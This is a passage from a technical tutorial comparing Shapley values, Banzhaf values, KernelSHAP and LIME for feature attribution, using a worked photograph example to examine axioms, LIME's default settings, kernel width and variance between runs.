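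Averaging over p is also a practical way to compute Shapley values. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique for computing averages from a few well-chosen points, needs only two values of p for the front wheel. The wheel's scores at p = 0.211 and p = 0.789 are 4.5 and 62.2, which average to 33.3. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) apply this technique to the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP. They found that eight values of p were enough to reach the limit of the computer's numerical precision, even for deep trees.

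### Getting the same scores from linear fits

Liu and colleagues prove briefly that a linear fit with equal weights returns the Banzhaf values. They code each feature as +1/2 if it is present and −1/2 if it is missing. For any two features, the product of their codes is +1/4 in the half of all subsets where both are present or both are missing, and −1/4 in the other half. These products sum to zero, so no feature's coefficient depends on any other's. Each coefficient is then the average of v over the subsets with the feature, minus the average over those without it. Pairing each subset with the one that differs only in that feature shows that this difference is the feature's average marginal contribution, which is its Banzhaf value. In the photograph, v averages 42.5 with the road and 12.5 without it, so the road's Banzhaf value is 30. It averages 40 with the front wheel and 15 without it,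 so the front wheel's Banzhaf value is 25.

Hammer and Holzman's theorem on this regression covers every real-valued v, and shows that the best linear fit matches v in its average value and in its average marginal contributions. Liu and colleagues present the regression as new, and write that Hammer and Holzman had covered only functions whose values are 0 or 1 and never fall when a feature is added, but that restriction applies only to the corollary about voting. Hammer and Holzman credit researchers on electrical circuits, who published an expression for the coefficients of such fits in 1961 and identified it with a known set of circuit parameters in 1965, the year of Banzhaf's paper.

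For the Shapley value, Lundberg and Lee weight each subset by

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. In place of the infinite weights on the empty and full sets, KernelSHAP sets the intercept to v of the empty set and requires the scores to add up to v(N) minus that intercept. With four regions, the remaining weights are 1/4 for subsets of one or three regions and 1/8 for subsets of two.

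The rule for B's lead over A still holds, because requiring a fixed sum affects every region's equation equally. The copies that show B without A now have weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4. The complete bicycle has a third of the total weight, so the average is 33.3 and B leads by 3.3. Since the scores must add up to 130, A gets 30 and the others 33.3. The econometricians Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau published this result in 1988. Hammer and Holzman quote it from a 1985 report by the same four.

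The weights are necessary as well as the requirement about the sum. Hammer and Holzman showed that if the scores must add up but every subset has the same weight, the fit returns the Banzhaf values plus an equal share of whatever is missing from the total. In the photograph, the Banzhaf values fall short of 130 by 25, so each of the four regions gains 6.25. The road ends up with 36.25 and each part of the bicycle with 31.25, so the road still ranks first. They consider it a serious drawback that a feature with no effect also gets a share. If the photograph had a fifth region of empty sky that never changed the output, the sky would score 5.

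The ranking depends on the complete bicycle's share of the total weight given to the four copies that show B without A. This share is 25% with equal weights, 33% with KernelSHAP's weights and 43% with LIME's. The road adds 30 points, so the parts of the bicycle rank first when the share exceeds 30%.

Marichal and Mathonet connect these fits to the scale from 0 to 1 by weighting each subset by the probability that independent tosses of a coin would produce it. The linear fit then returns the weighted Banzhaf values for that coin. Li and colleagues cite a broader result, that the scores of any semivalue equal the coefficients of some weighted linear fit plus the same constant for every feature. Every semivalue therefore gives the same feature ranking as some weighted linear fit.

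### LIME's position on the scale

LIME gives each part of the bicycle 45.3 points. A weighted Banzhaf value with p = 0.67 would give nearly the same score, since 100 × 0.67² is about 45. This p is close to the share of the kernel's total weight that goes to copies showing any given region, which is 65%.

The match with a weighted Banzhaf value is only approximate, because no single p reproduces LIME's weights. If each region were visible independently with probability p, each additional visible region would multiply a copy's weight by the same factor, p/(1 − p). Under LIME's kernel, going from no visible regions to one multiplies the weight by about 400, from one to two by 3.7, and from three to four by 1.15. This difference also explains why the road scores 32.2 although it always adds exactly 30. Any weighted Banzhaf value would give it 30, but under LIME's weights its coefficient includes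 a little of the interaction between the other regions.

The p that best matches LIME's scores also depends on the model. Suppose any one visible part of the bicycle were enough for the 100 points. The front wheel would then add something only when the frame and the rear wheel are both missing. Its Shapley value would still be 33.3 and its Banzhaf value 25, but its weighted Banzhaf value would be 100 × (1 − p)², which falls as p rises. LIME would give each part 6.1 points and the road 29.3. Matching 6.1 would require a p of 0.75, because a part's score depends on copies with few visible regions, to which LIME gives very little weight. LIME therefore gives higher scores than the other two methods to parts that the model needs together, and lower scores to parts that can replace each other.

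LIME can also differ from Shapley and Banzhaf values when the largest interaction involves only two features. If the two facts in the loan application were image regions, LIME with its default kernel would give almost exactly 30 points to income and 25 to the job, which are the drops from removing one fact at a time. With two features, the fit can match the model's output on three of the four subsets almost perfectly. It fits the empty subset poorly because that subset has so little weight.

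Most images have far more than four regions, which brings LIME closer to the Banzhaf value. When LIME uses fair coin tosses to choose which of 100 regions to show, almost every copy has about half of them visible, and the kernel gives these copies nearly equal weight. The copies that show any given region then have about 51% of the total weight. Garreau and Mardaoui tested LIME on an image of a handwritten digit, using a detector that output 1 if every pixel of a chosen shape was bright enough and 0 otherwise. They ran LIME five times with 1,000 copies each. When the shape was spread over k regions, each of those regions got a coefficient of about 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which matches its Banzhaf value.

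Adding irrelevant regions can therefore change LIME's ranking. Suppose the photograph had 96 more regions of sky that never affected the output. The Shapley and Banzhaf values of the original four regions would stay the same, but LIME's score for each part of the bicycle would fall from 45 to about 26, and the road would come first in LIME's ranking.

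## Which axioms each method satisfies

With its default image settings, LIME gives the road in the photograph 32.2 points, although the road always adds exactly 30. The Banzhaf values of the four regions add up to 105, although there are 130 points to explain. Each result breaks a condition that many people would expect attribution scores to meet. Game theorists call such conditions axioms and have proved that some short lists of axioms allow only one method.

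In this table, φᵢ(v) is the score of feature i when the value function is v.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅) |
| Null player | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0 |
| Symmetry | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that leaves out both i and j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) |
| Linearity | φ(c·v + w) = c·φ(v) + φ(w) for all value functions v and w and every number c |
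| Monotonicity | If v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) ≥ 0 |
| Strong monotonicity | If i's marginal contribution to every S is at least as large under v as under w, then φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w) |
| 2-efficiency | If i and j merge into one feature, the merged feature scores φᵢ(v) + φⱼ(v) |

*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) introduced strong monotonicity, which Lundberg and Lee call consistency. Some theorems replace the null player axiom with the stronger dummy player axiom, under which a feature that adds the same amount to every set must score that amount.

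The next table shows which axioms each method satisfies. Rescaled Banzhaf values are Banzhaf values multiplied by the number that makes them sum to v(N) − v(∅). The first LIME column uses the default kernel for images, and the second uses weights under which each feature is present or absent independently of the others. Both LIME columns assume a fit over all subsets, with no penalty and no limit on the number of features.

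| Axiom | Shapley | Banzhaf | Rescaled Banzhaf | LIME, default kernel | LIME, independent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Null player | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Strong monotonicity | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2-efficiency | No | Yes | No | No | Only when p = 1/2 |

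### Making the Banzhaf values add up

The Banzhaf values add up to 25 points less than the total because each of the bicycle's three parts gets only 25 of the 100 points their interaction is worth. Multiplying all four scores by 130/105 restores the total without changing the ranking. The road then gets 37.1 points and each part of the bicycle gets 31.0.

This repair breaks linearity. The photograph's v is the sum of two simpler value functions, one worth 30 points for the road and one worth 100 for the complete bicycle. If we rescale each function's scores before adding them, the road's Banzhaf value stays at 30, while the scores of the bicycle's three parts rise from 25 to 33.3 each, so the parts now rank above the road. The ranking therefore depends on whether we rescale before or after adding. Similarly, a random forest's output is the average of its trees' outputs, but its rescaled scores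 need not be the average of the trees' rescaled scores.

Sundararajan and Najmi defend linearity by arguing that attribution scores are a linear summary imposed on a model, so they should preserve any linear structure the model already has. The road's 30 points are part of that structure, but rescaling raises them to 37.1 because of an interaction that doesn't involve the road. Rescaling also violates strong monotonicity, because the road's marginal contributions are the same with or without the bicycle's function.

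Rescaling can reverse the signs of the scores. Suppose the classifier has another output, for "empty street", to which the road always adds 30 points and the complete bicycle subtracts 36. The Banzhaf values are 30 for the road and −9 for each of the bicycle's three parts, a total of 3. The output changes by −6, so rescaling multiplies every score by −2. The road ends up with −60, although it always raises the output, and each part of the bicycle ends up with 18, although no part ever raises it. If the bicycle subtracted 40 points instead, the Banzhaf values would add up to zero and no multiplier would work. Voting power does not have this problem, because another vote in favour never defeats a bill, but a model's features often push the output in opposite directions.

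Hammer and Holzman studied an alternative that adds an equal share of the shortfall to every score. It keeps linearity but gives nonzero scores to regions with no effect. Any correction that restores the total must violate null player, symmetry or linearity, because only the Shapley value satisfies all three together with efficiency.

### Merging and splitting features

Someone has to decide how to divide an input into features before scoring them. A text can be divided into words or sentences, and an image into ten regions or a hundred. Suppose the front wheel and the frame form a single region. The complete bicycle then consists of only two regions, so its 100 points become an interaction of order 2, and the merged region's Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 50. The separate Banzhaf values of the wheel and the frame also add up to 50, but their Shapley values add up to 66.7.

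Merging two members of an interaction of order k lowers its order to k − 1. Each member's Banzhaf share then doubles, from 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ to 1/2ᵏ⁻², so the merged feature gets exactly what the two features had together. Under the Shapley value, the two features together have 2/k and the merged feature has 1/(k − 1), which are equal only when k is 2. Under a weighted Banzhaf value, these shares are 2pᵏ⁻¹ and pᵏ⁻², which are equal for every k only when p is 1/2.

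| Method | Front wheel plus frame, scored separately | Merged region |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 66.7 | 50 |
| Banzhaf | 50 | 50 |
| Rescaled Banzhaf | 61.9 | 50 |
| LIME, default kernel | 90.6 | 76.9 |
| LIME, independent weights with p = 2/3 | 88.9 | 66.7 |

2-efficiency guarantees only that the merged pair's Banzhaf value equals the sum of the two separate values. When the front wheel and the frame become one region, the rear wheel's Banzhaf value rises from 25 to 50, although the rear wheel itself has not changed. Merging all three parts gives a region worth 100 points, while their separate Banzhaf values add up to 75. So adding the Banzhaf values of two neighbouring words gives the score of the two-word phrase, but adding the values of three words can give the wrong score for a three-word phrase. *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus, 2010) points out that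 the total of the Shapley values, by contrast, stays the same when all the features merge into one.

Splitting a feature causes the same difficulty in reverse. If we cut the frame into two regions and the classifier needs both, the bicycle's points become an interaction of order 4. The Shapley value gives each of the four parts 25, so the frame's total rises from 33.3 to 50, and the road now ranks above every part of the bicycle. The Banzhaf value gives each part 12.5, so the frame's total stays at 25 but each wheel's score falls by half. Under either method, comparing scores across segmentations of the same image can be misleading. Under the Shapley value, someone could make the frame look more important by cutting it into more pieces and adding up their scores.

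### A region that has no effect

If the classifier ignored the road, so that v was 100 for any image with the complete bicycle and 0 otherwise, LIME's default kernel would still give the road about 2.2 points. The road's score in the original photograph exceeds 30 by these same 2.2 points.

They come from the way the kernel weights the copies. Copies that hide several regions get little weight, so the copies without the road that matter to the fit usually hide little else. By weight, each part of the bicycle is visible in 72% of the copies that hide the road and 62% of the copies that show it. The complete bicycle is visible in 31% of the copies that hide the road and 19% of those that show it. As a result, v is on average 12.06 points lower in copies that show the road.

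The linear model has to reproduce this gap. It gives each part of the bicycle 45.3 points. Those parts are visible less often when the road is visible, so they alone would make the gap 14.23 points. The fit removes the excess by giving the road 2.17 points. If the interaction were worth −100 instead of 100, the road would get −2.17. A road that always added 1 point would then score −1.17, which also violates monotonicity.

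With independent weights, every part of the bicycle is visible equally often with and without the road. The average of v is therefore the same in both groups, and the road's coefficient has no gap to correct. A kernel gives independent weights if it multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor for every hidden region, and the fit then returns weighted Banzhaf values. If each hidden region halves the weight, p is 2/3, and the fit gives the road exactly 30 points and each part of the bicycle 44.4. The bicycle scores are close to those from LIME's default kernel, so this kernel keeps LIME's emphasis on nearly complete images without the leak.

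KernelSHAP's weights are not independent, but combined with its fixed total they also give a score of zero to a feature with no effect. LIME's non-zero scores for such features should matter most when there are few features, since the kernel hardly varies between copies when there are many. Random sampling also produces small non-zero scores, because in any finite set of copies the road will by chance be visible more often with some regions than with others.

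### When LIME is linear and symmetric

LIME is linear if it uses the same weighted copies for every model and keeps every feature. Each coefficient of its least-squares fit is then a fixed weighted sum of the model's outputs, even with the ridge penalty. Doubling the outputs therefore doubles the coefficients, and adding two models' outputs adds their coefficients. If LIME draws new copies for each model, linearity is only approximate.

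Limiting the number of features causes a bigger problem, because the choice of features depends on v. If LIME kept only the three regions with the largest coefficients, the road in the photograph would get no score. If the road's function were scored separately, LIME would give the road 30 points, so the separate scores would no longer add up to the scores for the whole.

LIME satisfies symmetry only if the two features appear in its copies in the same way. They do when LIME fits to all subsets, because every subset with the front wheel but not the frame has a counterpart with the frame but not the front wheel. In a random sample, these subsets are only roughly balanced. Limiting LIME to two features would break symmetry completely, because it would have to keep two of the bicycle's three interchangeable parts and drop the third.

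Sliwinski and colleagues list six axioms for scores that describe how changing a feature would affect a classification. They say that LIME "clearly violates" four of them by translating each input into ones and zeros. These four, none of which is one of Shapley's axioms, require the scores to stay the same when the same amounts are added to every row of the data, to rotate in the same way as the data, to change continuously with the data, and to stay the same when the two class labels are swapped.

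The rotation axiom is a poor basis for choosing between LIME and the other two methods, because Shapley and Banzhaf values computed by removing columns fail it too. Rotating a table of incomes and ages produces columns that mix the two, and removing a mixed column is not the same as removing income or age. The axiom suits pixels or physical coordinates better than loan applications, where an applicant wants to hear about income, not a blend of income and age. Continuity matters more for tabular data, because LIME's bins can make the scores jump when a value crosses the edge of a bin.

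### What the uniqueness theorems assume

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists Shapley's 1953 axioms as efficiency, symmetry and linearity, where linearity means only that when games are added, their scores add too. His version of efficiency says that if a set T contains every feature that affects v, the scores within T must add up to v(T), with v of the empty set taken as zero. This includes the null player axiom, because adding a feature with no effect to T leaves the total unchanged, so that feature must score zero.

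The photograph shows how these axioms determine the scores. In the part of v worth 30, only the road has an effect, so it gets all 30 points. In the part worth 100, the road gets nothing, symmetry gives the three parts of the bicycle equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores add up to 100. Linearity lets us add the two results, which gives 30 for the road and 33.3 for each part of the bicycle. Since every v splits into parts like these, the axioms determine the scores for every model.

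Young proved that the Shapley value is also the only method that satisfies symmetry, efficiency and strong monotonicity, without assuming linearity or the null player axiom. His argument first compares v with a function that is zero everywhere. Under that function, every feature scores zero by symmetry and efficiency. A feature that never changes v has marginal contributions of zero under both functions, so by strong monotonicity it also scores zero under v. In the photograph, the next step is to compare v with the road's function alone. The other regions score zero under that function, so the road scores 30 by efficiency. The road makes the same marginal contributions in the whole photograph, so it scores 30 there too. The parts of the bicycle share the remaining 100 points equally, by symmetry.

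Someone who rejects linearity would also have to reject at least one of strong monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency to justify a method other than Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee based their theorem on Young's result but left out symmetry, which they wrongly describe as redundant. A method that always credits income first and the job second is a counterexample. In the loan example, it gives income 10 points and the job 25, which add up to the required 35. Neither score can fall when that feature's marginal contributions stay the same or grow, and a feature absent from the input would score zero. The method therefore meets all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions, yet the Shapley values are 20 and 15. Their conclusion holds if symmetry is added as a condition, and hardly anyone would object to adding it.

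*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that Shapley's axioms determine the Shapley value uniquely even when they are applied only to v, to the versions of v restricted to some of its features, and to the sums and differences of these. For the photograph, the restricted versions are the same image with certain regions permanently grey. This result largely answers the objection that a theorem about every possible v has little bearing on explaining a single output.

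Many methods satisfy the remaining axioms if efficiency is dropped. *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1979) defines a semivalue as a method that is linear, symmetric and monotonic, and that returns each feature's own contribution whenever v has no interactions. The paper proves that the semivalues are exactly the averages of weighted Banzhaf values over p. Each probability distribution over p gives a different semivalue, and the Shapley value is the only one that is efficient.

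This theorem assumes that the method applies to any number of features and that adding a feature with no effect leaves the other scores unchanged. For a fixed number of features, other methods are possible, such as averaging a feature's marginal contributions only over sets of two other features. With the photograph's four regions, this gives each part of the bicycle 33.3 points. Adding a fifth region of empty sky would reduce that to 16.7, because the other two parts of the bicycle would then be one of six possible pairs instead of one of three. Dubey and colleagues' result excludes such methods. One of their proofs uses de Finetti's theorem from probability theory, which implies that if there can be any number of features and their labels do not matter, the random set behaves as if someone had drawn p at random and then included each feature independently with probability p.

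In *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, Lehrer (1988) combined a version of three axioms common to all semivalues with a fourth about merging features. In Casajus's account, the fourth axiom requires that merging two features never lower their combined score. This condition is weaker than 2-efficiency, but the two are equivalent for a linear method. Reversing the sign of v reverses the sign of every score, so if merging never lowers the combined score for −v, it never raises it for v. The Shapley value fails even the weaker condition, since merging the front wheel and the frame lowers their combined score from 66.7 to 50.

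Later work needed fewer assumptions. Nowak (1997), in *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom*, replaced linearity with Young's condition that a feature's score depends only on its marginal contributions. Casajus then proved that the dummy player axiom and 2-efficiency are enough to determine the Banzhaf value, and corrected his earlier claim that none of the axioms in his own longer list was redundant. Neither axiom is enough alone, because giving every feature zero also satisfies 2-efficiency and the Shapley value also satisfies the dummy player axiom.

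The bicycle example shows how two such simple axioms can determine a score. Let b, c and d be the unknown scores of parts B, C and D when v is 100 for all three together and 0 for any other combination.

1. Merge D into B. Two regions remain, worth 100 together and nothing apart, and the first of them scores b + d.
2. Merge D into C instead. The two remaining regions have exactly the same v as before, and the second of them scores c + d.
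3. Merge those two regions into one. It always adds 100 points, so the dummy player axiom gives it a score of 100. By 2-efficiency, b + c + 2d = 100.
4. Repeat the argument with C and then B in the place of D. This gives b + 2c + d = 100 and 2b + c + d = 100.

The only solution is 25 for each part, which is the Banzhaf value. We did not need to assume that the three parts should score equally. Casajus observes that 2-efficiency contains a strong symmetry requirement, a point earlier authors seem to have missed.

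### Which axioms an explanation needs

The null player axiom is the easiest to justify. Someone checking whether a model uses postcode needs that feature to score zero if it has no effect on v, and LIME's default kernel does not guarantee this. Independent weights fix the problem with no real drawback, so there seems to be little reason to use the default kernel when the number of features is small.

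LIME's default kernel violates two of the conditions in Lundberg and Lee's theorem, efficiency and consistency. Banzhaf values violate only efficiency, which requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline value. Efficiency is therefore the only reason the theorem gives to prefer Shapley values to Banzhaf values.

Sundararajan and Najmi build efficiency into the problem, which they define as distributing the entire difference between the output and a baseline. Dubey and colleagues agree that efficiency is natural when the aim is fair division, but they studied methods without it because researchers had become interested in the prospects of playing a particular role in a game. Both positions can be right, since itemising an insurance premium means dividing a total, while an audit can measure a postcode's influence without one.

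A reader who takes the scores as amounts needs a correct total, and presumably also wants each amount to depend only on what that feature adds. Rescaled Banzhaf values have the correct total, 130, but they assign the road 37.1 points, which is more than the road adds to any set of features. Efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity express the reader's requirements, and by Young's theorem only the Shapley value satisfies all three. This is a good argument for using Shapley values in itemised explanations.

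The argument for efficiency does not carry over to rankings. Efficiency alone does not affect the order of the scores, since multiplying them all by a positive number changes only their total. Li and colleagues report that researchers often regard it as a mere normalisation, and so redundant when only the ranking matters. But efficiency does affect the order when it is required together with the other axioms. It then selects the even spread over p, which is the Shapley value, and in the photograph this places the parts of the bicycle above the road. A requirement about totals would therefore decide which region comes first, even for someone who needs only a ranking. Li and colleagues also question linearity, and cite experiments in which other semivalues often did better than the Shapley value in practical tasks.

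The case for 2-efficiency is weaker than its role in the theorems suggests. It helps when two columns could reasonably count as one, such as latitude and longitude, because their separate Banzhaf values add up to the value of the merged column. But merging them may still change the other features' scores, and the equality may not hold when three columns are merged. An analyst who is unsure how to group the features would do better to compute the scores under several groupings.

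Outside these uses, the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf values depends on whether one accepts efficiency or 2-efficiency, and the theorems give no reason to accept either. Sliwinski and colleagues, whose own axioms lead to another family of methods, strongly doubt that any single set of axioms is correct for every purpose. Karczmarz and colleagues cite a similar view from Annick Laruelle's research on voting power. She argued that axioms alone cannot determine which power index to use, partly because axioms that look basic can have paradoxical consequences. She suggested comparing the probabilities behind the indices instead, using the Shapley value when the order of the players matters and the Banzhaf value when it does not. This test does not decide between the two values for features, because the Shapley value can also be defined without an order. A more useful question for an auditor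 is how much of the input is likely to be missing when the model is in use.

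## Setting up LIME

LIME's scores for the photograph, 45.3 for each part of the bicycle and 32.2 for the road, came from its default settings for images. The defaults for tables and text are quite different and can give very different scores for the same v. Using the defaults therefore still involves several choices that affect the result.

### The algorithm and its defaults

Copies of the package's source code are available online, with the text and image versions on uithub, a site that displays code repositories as text, and the version for tables on Hugging Face. All three versions fit a weighted linear model to a set of samples, the first of which is the original input and the rest altered copies of it. By default, they weight each sample by exp(−d² / 2w²), where d is its distance from the original and w is the kernel width, and use a ridge penalty λ of 1, but their other defaults differ.

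| Setting | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Columns, with numeric ones cut at the quartiles | Distinct words | Patches of similar colour |
| Drawing a copy | Pick a bin for each column, at its frequency in the training data | Pick how many words to delete, from one to all of them, then which ones | Toss a fair coin for each region |
| Replacement | A random value from the bin | Nothing | The region's average colour |
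| Number of copies | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine, times 100 | Cosine |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √n | 25 | 0.25 |
| Features reported | 10 | 10 | All |

The kernels for text and images are really the same, because the factor of 100 in the distance cancels the larger width.

If the user asks for six features or fewer, LIME starts with none and repeatedly adds the feature that most improves the fit. For a larger number, it fits all the features with a very small penalty and keeps those with the largest coefficients. In both cases, it then refits the selected features with the full penalty.

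By default, LIME for text treats all occurrences of a word as one feature and deletes them together. This is unsuitable for a model that depends on word order. Switching off the "bow" (bag of words) setting makes LIME score each position separately and replace each removed word with a placeholder.

When a copy keeps a numeric column's bin, LIME still draws a new value from within that bin. If an applicant earns 41,000 and the bin runs from 35,000 to 50,000, a copy that counts as keeping the income may contain 48,000. The scores therefore describe people in the same bins as the applicant, and the applicant's exact values appear only in the first copy. Users can switch off the bins, but LIME then draws values around the average of the training data unless they change another setting to centre the draws on the applicant. The project's list of planned work includes finding alternatives to bins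 and better ways to sample around a row.

### One value function under three sets of defaults

For tables, d² is the number of columns whose bin has changed, so each changed column multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor, exp(−1 / 2w²). Because each column affects the weight independently, the fit produces weighted Banzhaf values. Unlike the default kernel for images, the default kernel for tables therefore gives no points to columns that have no effect.

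The value of p depends on how often a copy keeps the applicant's bin and on the kernel. If q is the share of training rows in that bin, then

p = q / [ q + (1 − q) × exp(−1 / 2w²) ]

Quartile bins make q equal to 1/4. With ten columns, the default width is 2.37 and p is 0.27, barely more than with no kernel. Most copies share only two or three of the ten bins with the applicant, and about 2% share six or more. With these defaults, LIME's explanations mostly describe people who differ from the applicant in most columns, even though the explanations are supposed to be local.

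Text LIME has a different problem with short texts, because it deletes at least one word from every copy except the original. Suppose a text has four words and the same v as the photograph, so that the first word always adds 30 points and the other three add 100 only when all three are present. Apart from the original, the only copies that contain all three lack the first word. The fit therefore attributes the missing 100 points to the presence of the first word, whose score falls from 30 to 8.5.

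The next table shows the scores for this v under each set of defaults, assuming unlimited copies and no penalty. For tabular data, "present" means the column keeps its bin. The larger inputs contain the same four features plus others that have no effect.

| Input | Feature that always adds 30 | Each of the three that add 100 together |
|---|---|---|
| Image, 4 regions | 32.2 | 45.3 |
| Image, 100 regions | 30 | 26 |
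| Text, 4 words | 8.5 | 30.2 |
| Text, 100 words | 30 | about 44 |
| Table, 4 columns | 30 | 8.6 |
| Table, 10 columns | 30 | 7.1 |

With four image regions, LIME favours features that the model needs together, but with tables it gives these features lower scores and favours those that are each enough alone. If a table had ten columns and any one of three were enough for the 100 points, each of the three would score 100 × 0.73², or about 54, compared with a Banzhaf value of 25. An analyst who takes a low LIME score in a table to mean that the model hardly uses the column could easily be wrong.

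### Changing the kernel width

On the four-region photograph, changing the kernel width moves LIME's scores between those of two methods that users might consider alternatives to it. These scores again come from all 16 subsets, with no penalty.

| Kernel width | A (road) | B, C and D, each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 27.6 | 91.3 |
| 0.25 (default) | 32.2 | 45.3 |
| 0.5 | 32.4 | 32.0 |
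| 1 | 30.8 | 27.0 |
| Very wide | 30.0 | 25.0 |

With a narrow kernel, almost all the weight goes to the whole photograph and the four copies that hide one region. The linear model has an intercept and four coefficients, so it can match these five outputs exactly. Each coefficient is the drop in output from hiding that region alone, which is 100 points for any part of the bicycle. With a very wide kernel, every copy has the same weight and the coefficients are the Banzhaf values. As the kernel widens, the road's coefficient overtakes those of the bicycle parts at a width of about 0.48, just under twice the default.

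In practice, the ridge penalty shrinks the scores when the kernel is narrow. LIME's 1,000 copies include about 62 of each subset. At a width of 0.05, the copies that hide one region have so little weight that the penalty pulls the scores down to about 61 for each part of the bicycle and 17 for the road. At 0.03, every score is below 1. The problem is worse with 100 regions, because hardly any copy is close to the original. At a width of 0.05, the altered copies then have a combined weight of about 0.005, while the penalty is still 1, so all the scores are close to zero. Anyone who narrows the kernel to get a more local explanation should reduce the penalty too.

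There is no agreed way to choose the width. *LIME and Neighborhood*, a textbook chapter, argues that the definition of a neighbourhood is arbitrary without prior information, and that a choice is much harder to defend when a model has many inputs than when it has few. According to the documentation of ELI5, another explanation package, neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations.

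Other implementations of LIME have different defaults and options. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image* wraps LIME with a default width of 25 for images, a hundred times LIME's own. With cosine distances, this gives every copy a weight between 0.999 and 1, so the road in the photograph would rank first instead of last. The width of 25 suits LIME's text version, where distances are a hundred times larger, but DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* also uses it for tables. ELI5 has its own method for drawing copies of tabular data, based on an estimate of the data's density. R-universe's *Package 'lime'* documents a version for R that by default divides an image into 50 regions and hides them with grey. DEEL's *LIME* describes a version in another explanation library that can measure distance on the original inputs instead of on the ones and zeros.

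So LIME is better understood as a family of explanations, one for each combination of settings. For tables, at least, a sensible way to choose among them is to decide what share p of the columns should keep their bins, then solve the formula for the width w. With quartile bins, w = 0.67 gives p = 1/2 for any number of columns.

### When a feature that the model uses scores near zero

Several papers derive the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg published the first formulas in 2020, for linear models of tabular data. They found that the coefficients are proportional to the model's gradient (its rate of change in each column), but that poor settings can make LIME miss an important feature. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau, 2020) then examined the tabular version more closely.

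When a model adds up separate effects of its columns, LIME with the default bins gives each column a coefficient equal to the average effect of values in the applicant's bin minus the average effect of values in the other bins. This follows from how LIME draws the copies. The kernel width makes no difference, because the model has no interactions for it to weight.

This difference can be zero even for a column that determines the model's output. Suppose a model outputs 100 for incomes above 45,000 and 0 otherwise, and an applicant earns 48,000. The applicant's bin runs from 35,000 to 50,000, and a third of the values LIME draws from it are above 45,000, so the average output for that bin is 33.3. The two lower bins give 0 and the highest gives 100, so their average is also 33.3, and income gets a coefficient of zero. Drawing more copies would not change this. The marginal rule would give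 income about 67 points, because the applicant's actual income produces 100. LIME also offers decile bins, which would make a zero coefficient less likely here because only about a tenth of applicants, instead of a quarter, would fall in the bin that contains the cut-off.

In images, the replacement colour can hide a feature's influence on the model. If a model adds up pixel values with fixed weights, a region's coefficient is the sum over its pixels of the weight times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. LIME's default replacement is the region's average colour, and Garreau and Mardaoui note that its default segmentation algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels into patches of similar colour or brightness. A patch of perfectly uniform colour would be replaced by itself, so its coefficient would be zero however much the model relied on it. Replacing every region with one fixed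 colour avoids this, except for regions that already have that colour.

When a shape covers many regions, each region can also get a very low score. Garreau and Mardaoui's result for shape detectors implies that if a shape covers ten regions, each would score only about 1/512 of the output, although hiding any one would make the detector fail. Larger regions would raise the scores, because the shape would cover fewer of them.

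### How much the scores vary between runs

Running LIME twice on the same input usually gives two slightly different explanations, because each run draws new copies. How much they differ depends mainly on how badly a linear model fits v. If v has no interactions and the replacements are fixed, the linear model fits every copy exactly, and only the small effect of the penalty varies between runs.

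For an image with n regions and m copies, if the kernel gives the copies nearly equal weight, a coefficient's standard error is about

2σ / √(m − n)

where σ is the typical size of the linear model's error. In the photograph with 100 regions, σ is 25 points, because no linear model can reproduce the three-way interaction. With 1,000 copies, the standard error is 50 / √900, or about 1.7 points. The road leads each part of the bicycle by about 4 points, and the standard error of that gap is about 2.4. A normal approximation implies that at least one part of the bicycle would rank above the road in about 8% of runs. With 4,000 copies, this would happen in fewer than one run in a thousand.

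With tables, LIME adds further noise by drawing new values within each bin, so two copies with the same ones and zeros can have different outputs. With images, the code also picks a random seed for the segmentation algorithm. If the seed changes the borders of the regions, the two runs score different features.

The most direct way to measure the variation is to repeat the explanation:

1. Fix the features, including the bins or the borders of the regions.
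2. Run LIME about 20 times, with a different random seed each time.
3. Compute the standard deviation of each feature's score across the runs.
4. Count how many of the top five features each pair of runs has in common.

The standard deviations show which differences between scores are too small to trust, and the overlap shows whether a reader would see the same list of features on another run. Step 4 alone can overstate how unstable the explanation is if the fifth and sixth features are nearly tied, since swapping them hardly changes the explanation.

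Setting the seed makes an explanation repeatable but not more accurate. Another seed could give a different explanation, so someone could try several and report the one they liked best.

Drawing four times as many copies halves the standard error. Using fewer and larger regions can also help, but it changes the features being explained. With ten features or fewer and fixed replacements, one can remove the sampling noise completely by running the model on every subset. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, about as many as the copies LIME draws for an image by default. For tables, lime also offers Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws more evenly over the range of values.

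### Versions designed to be more stable

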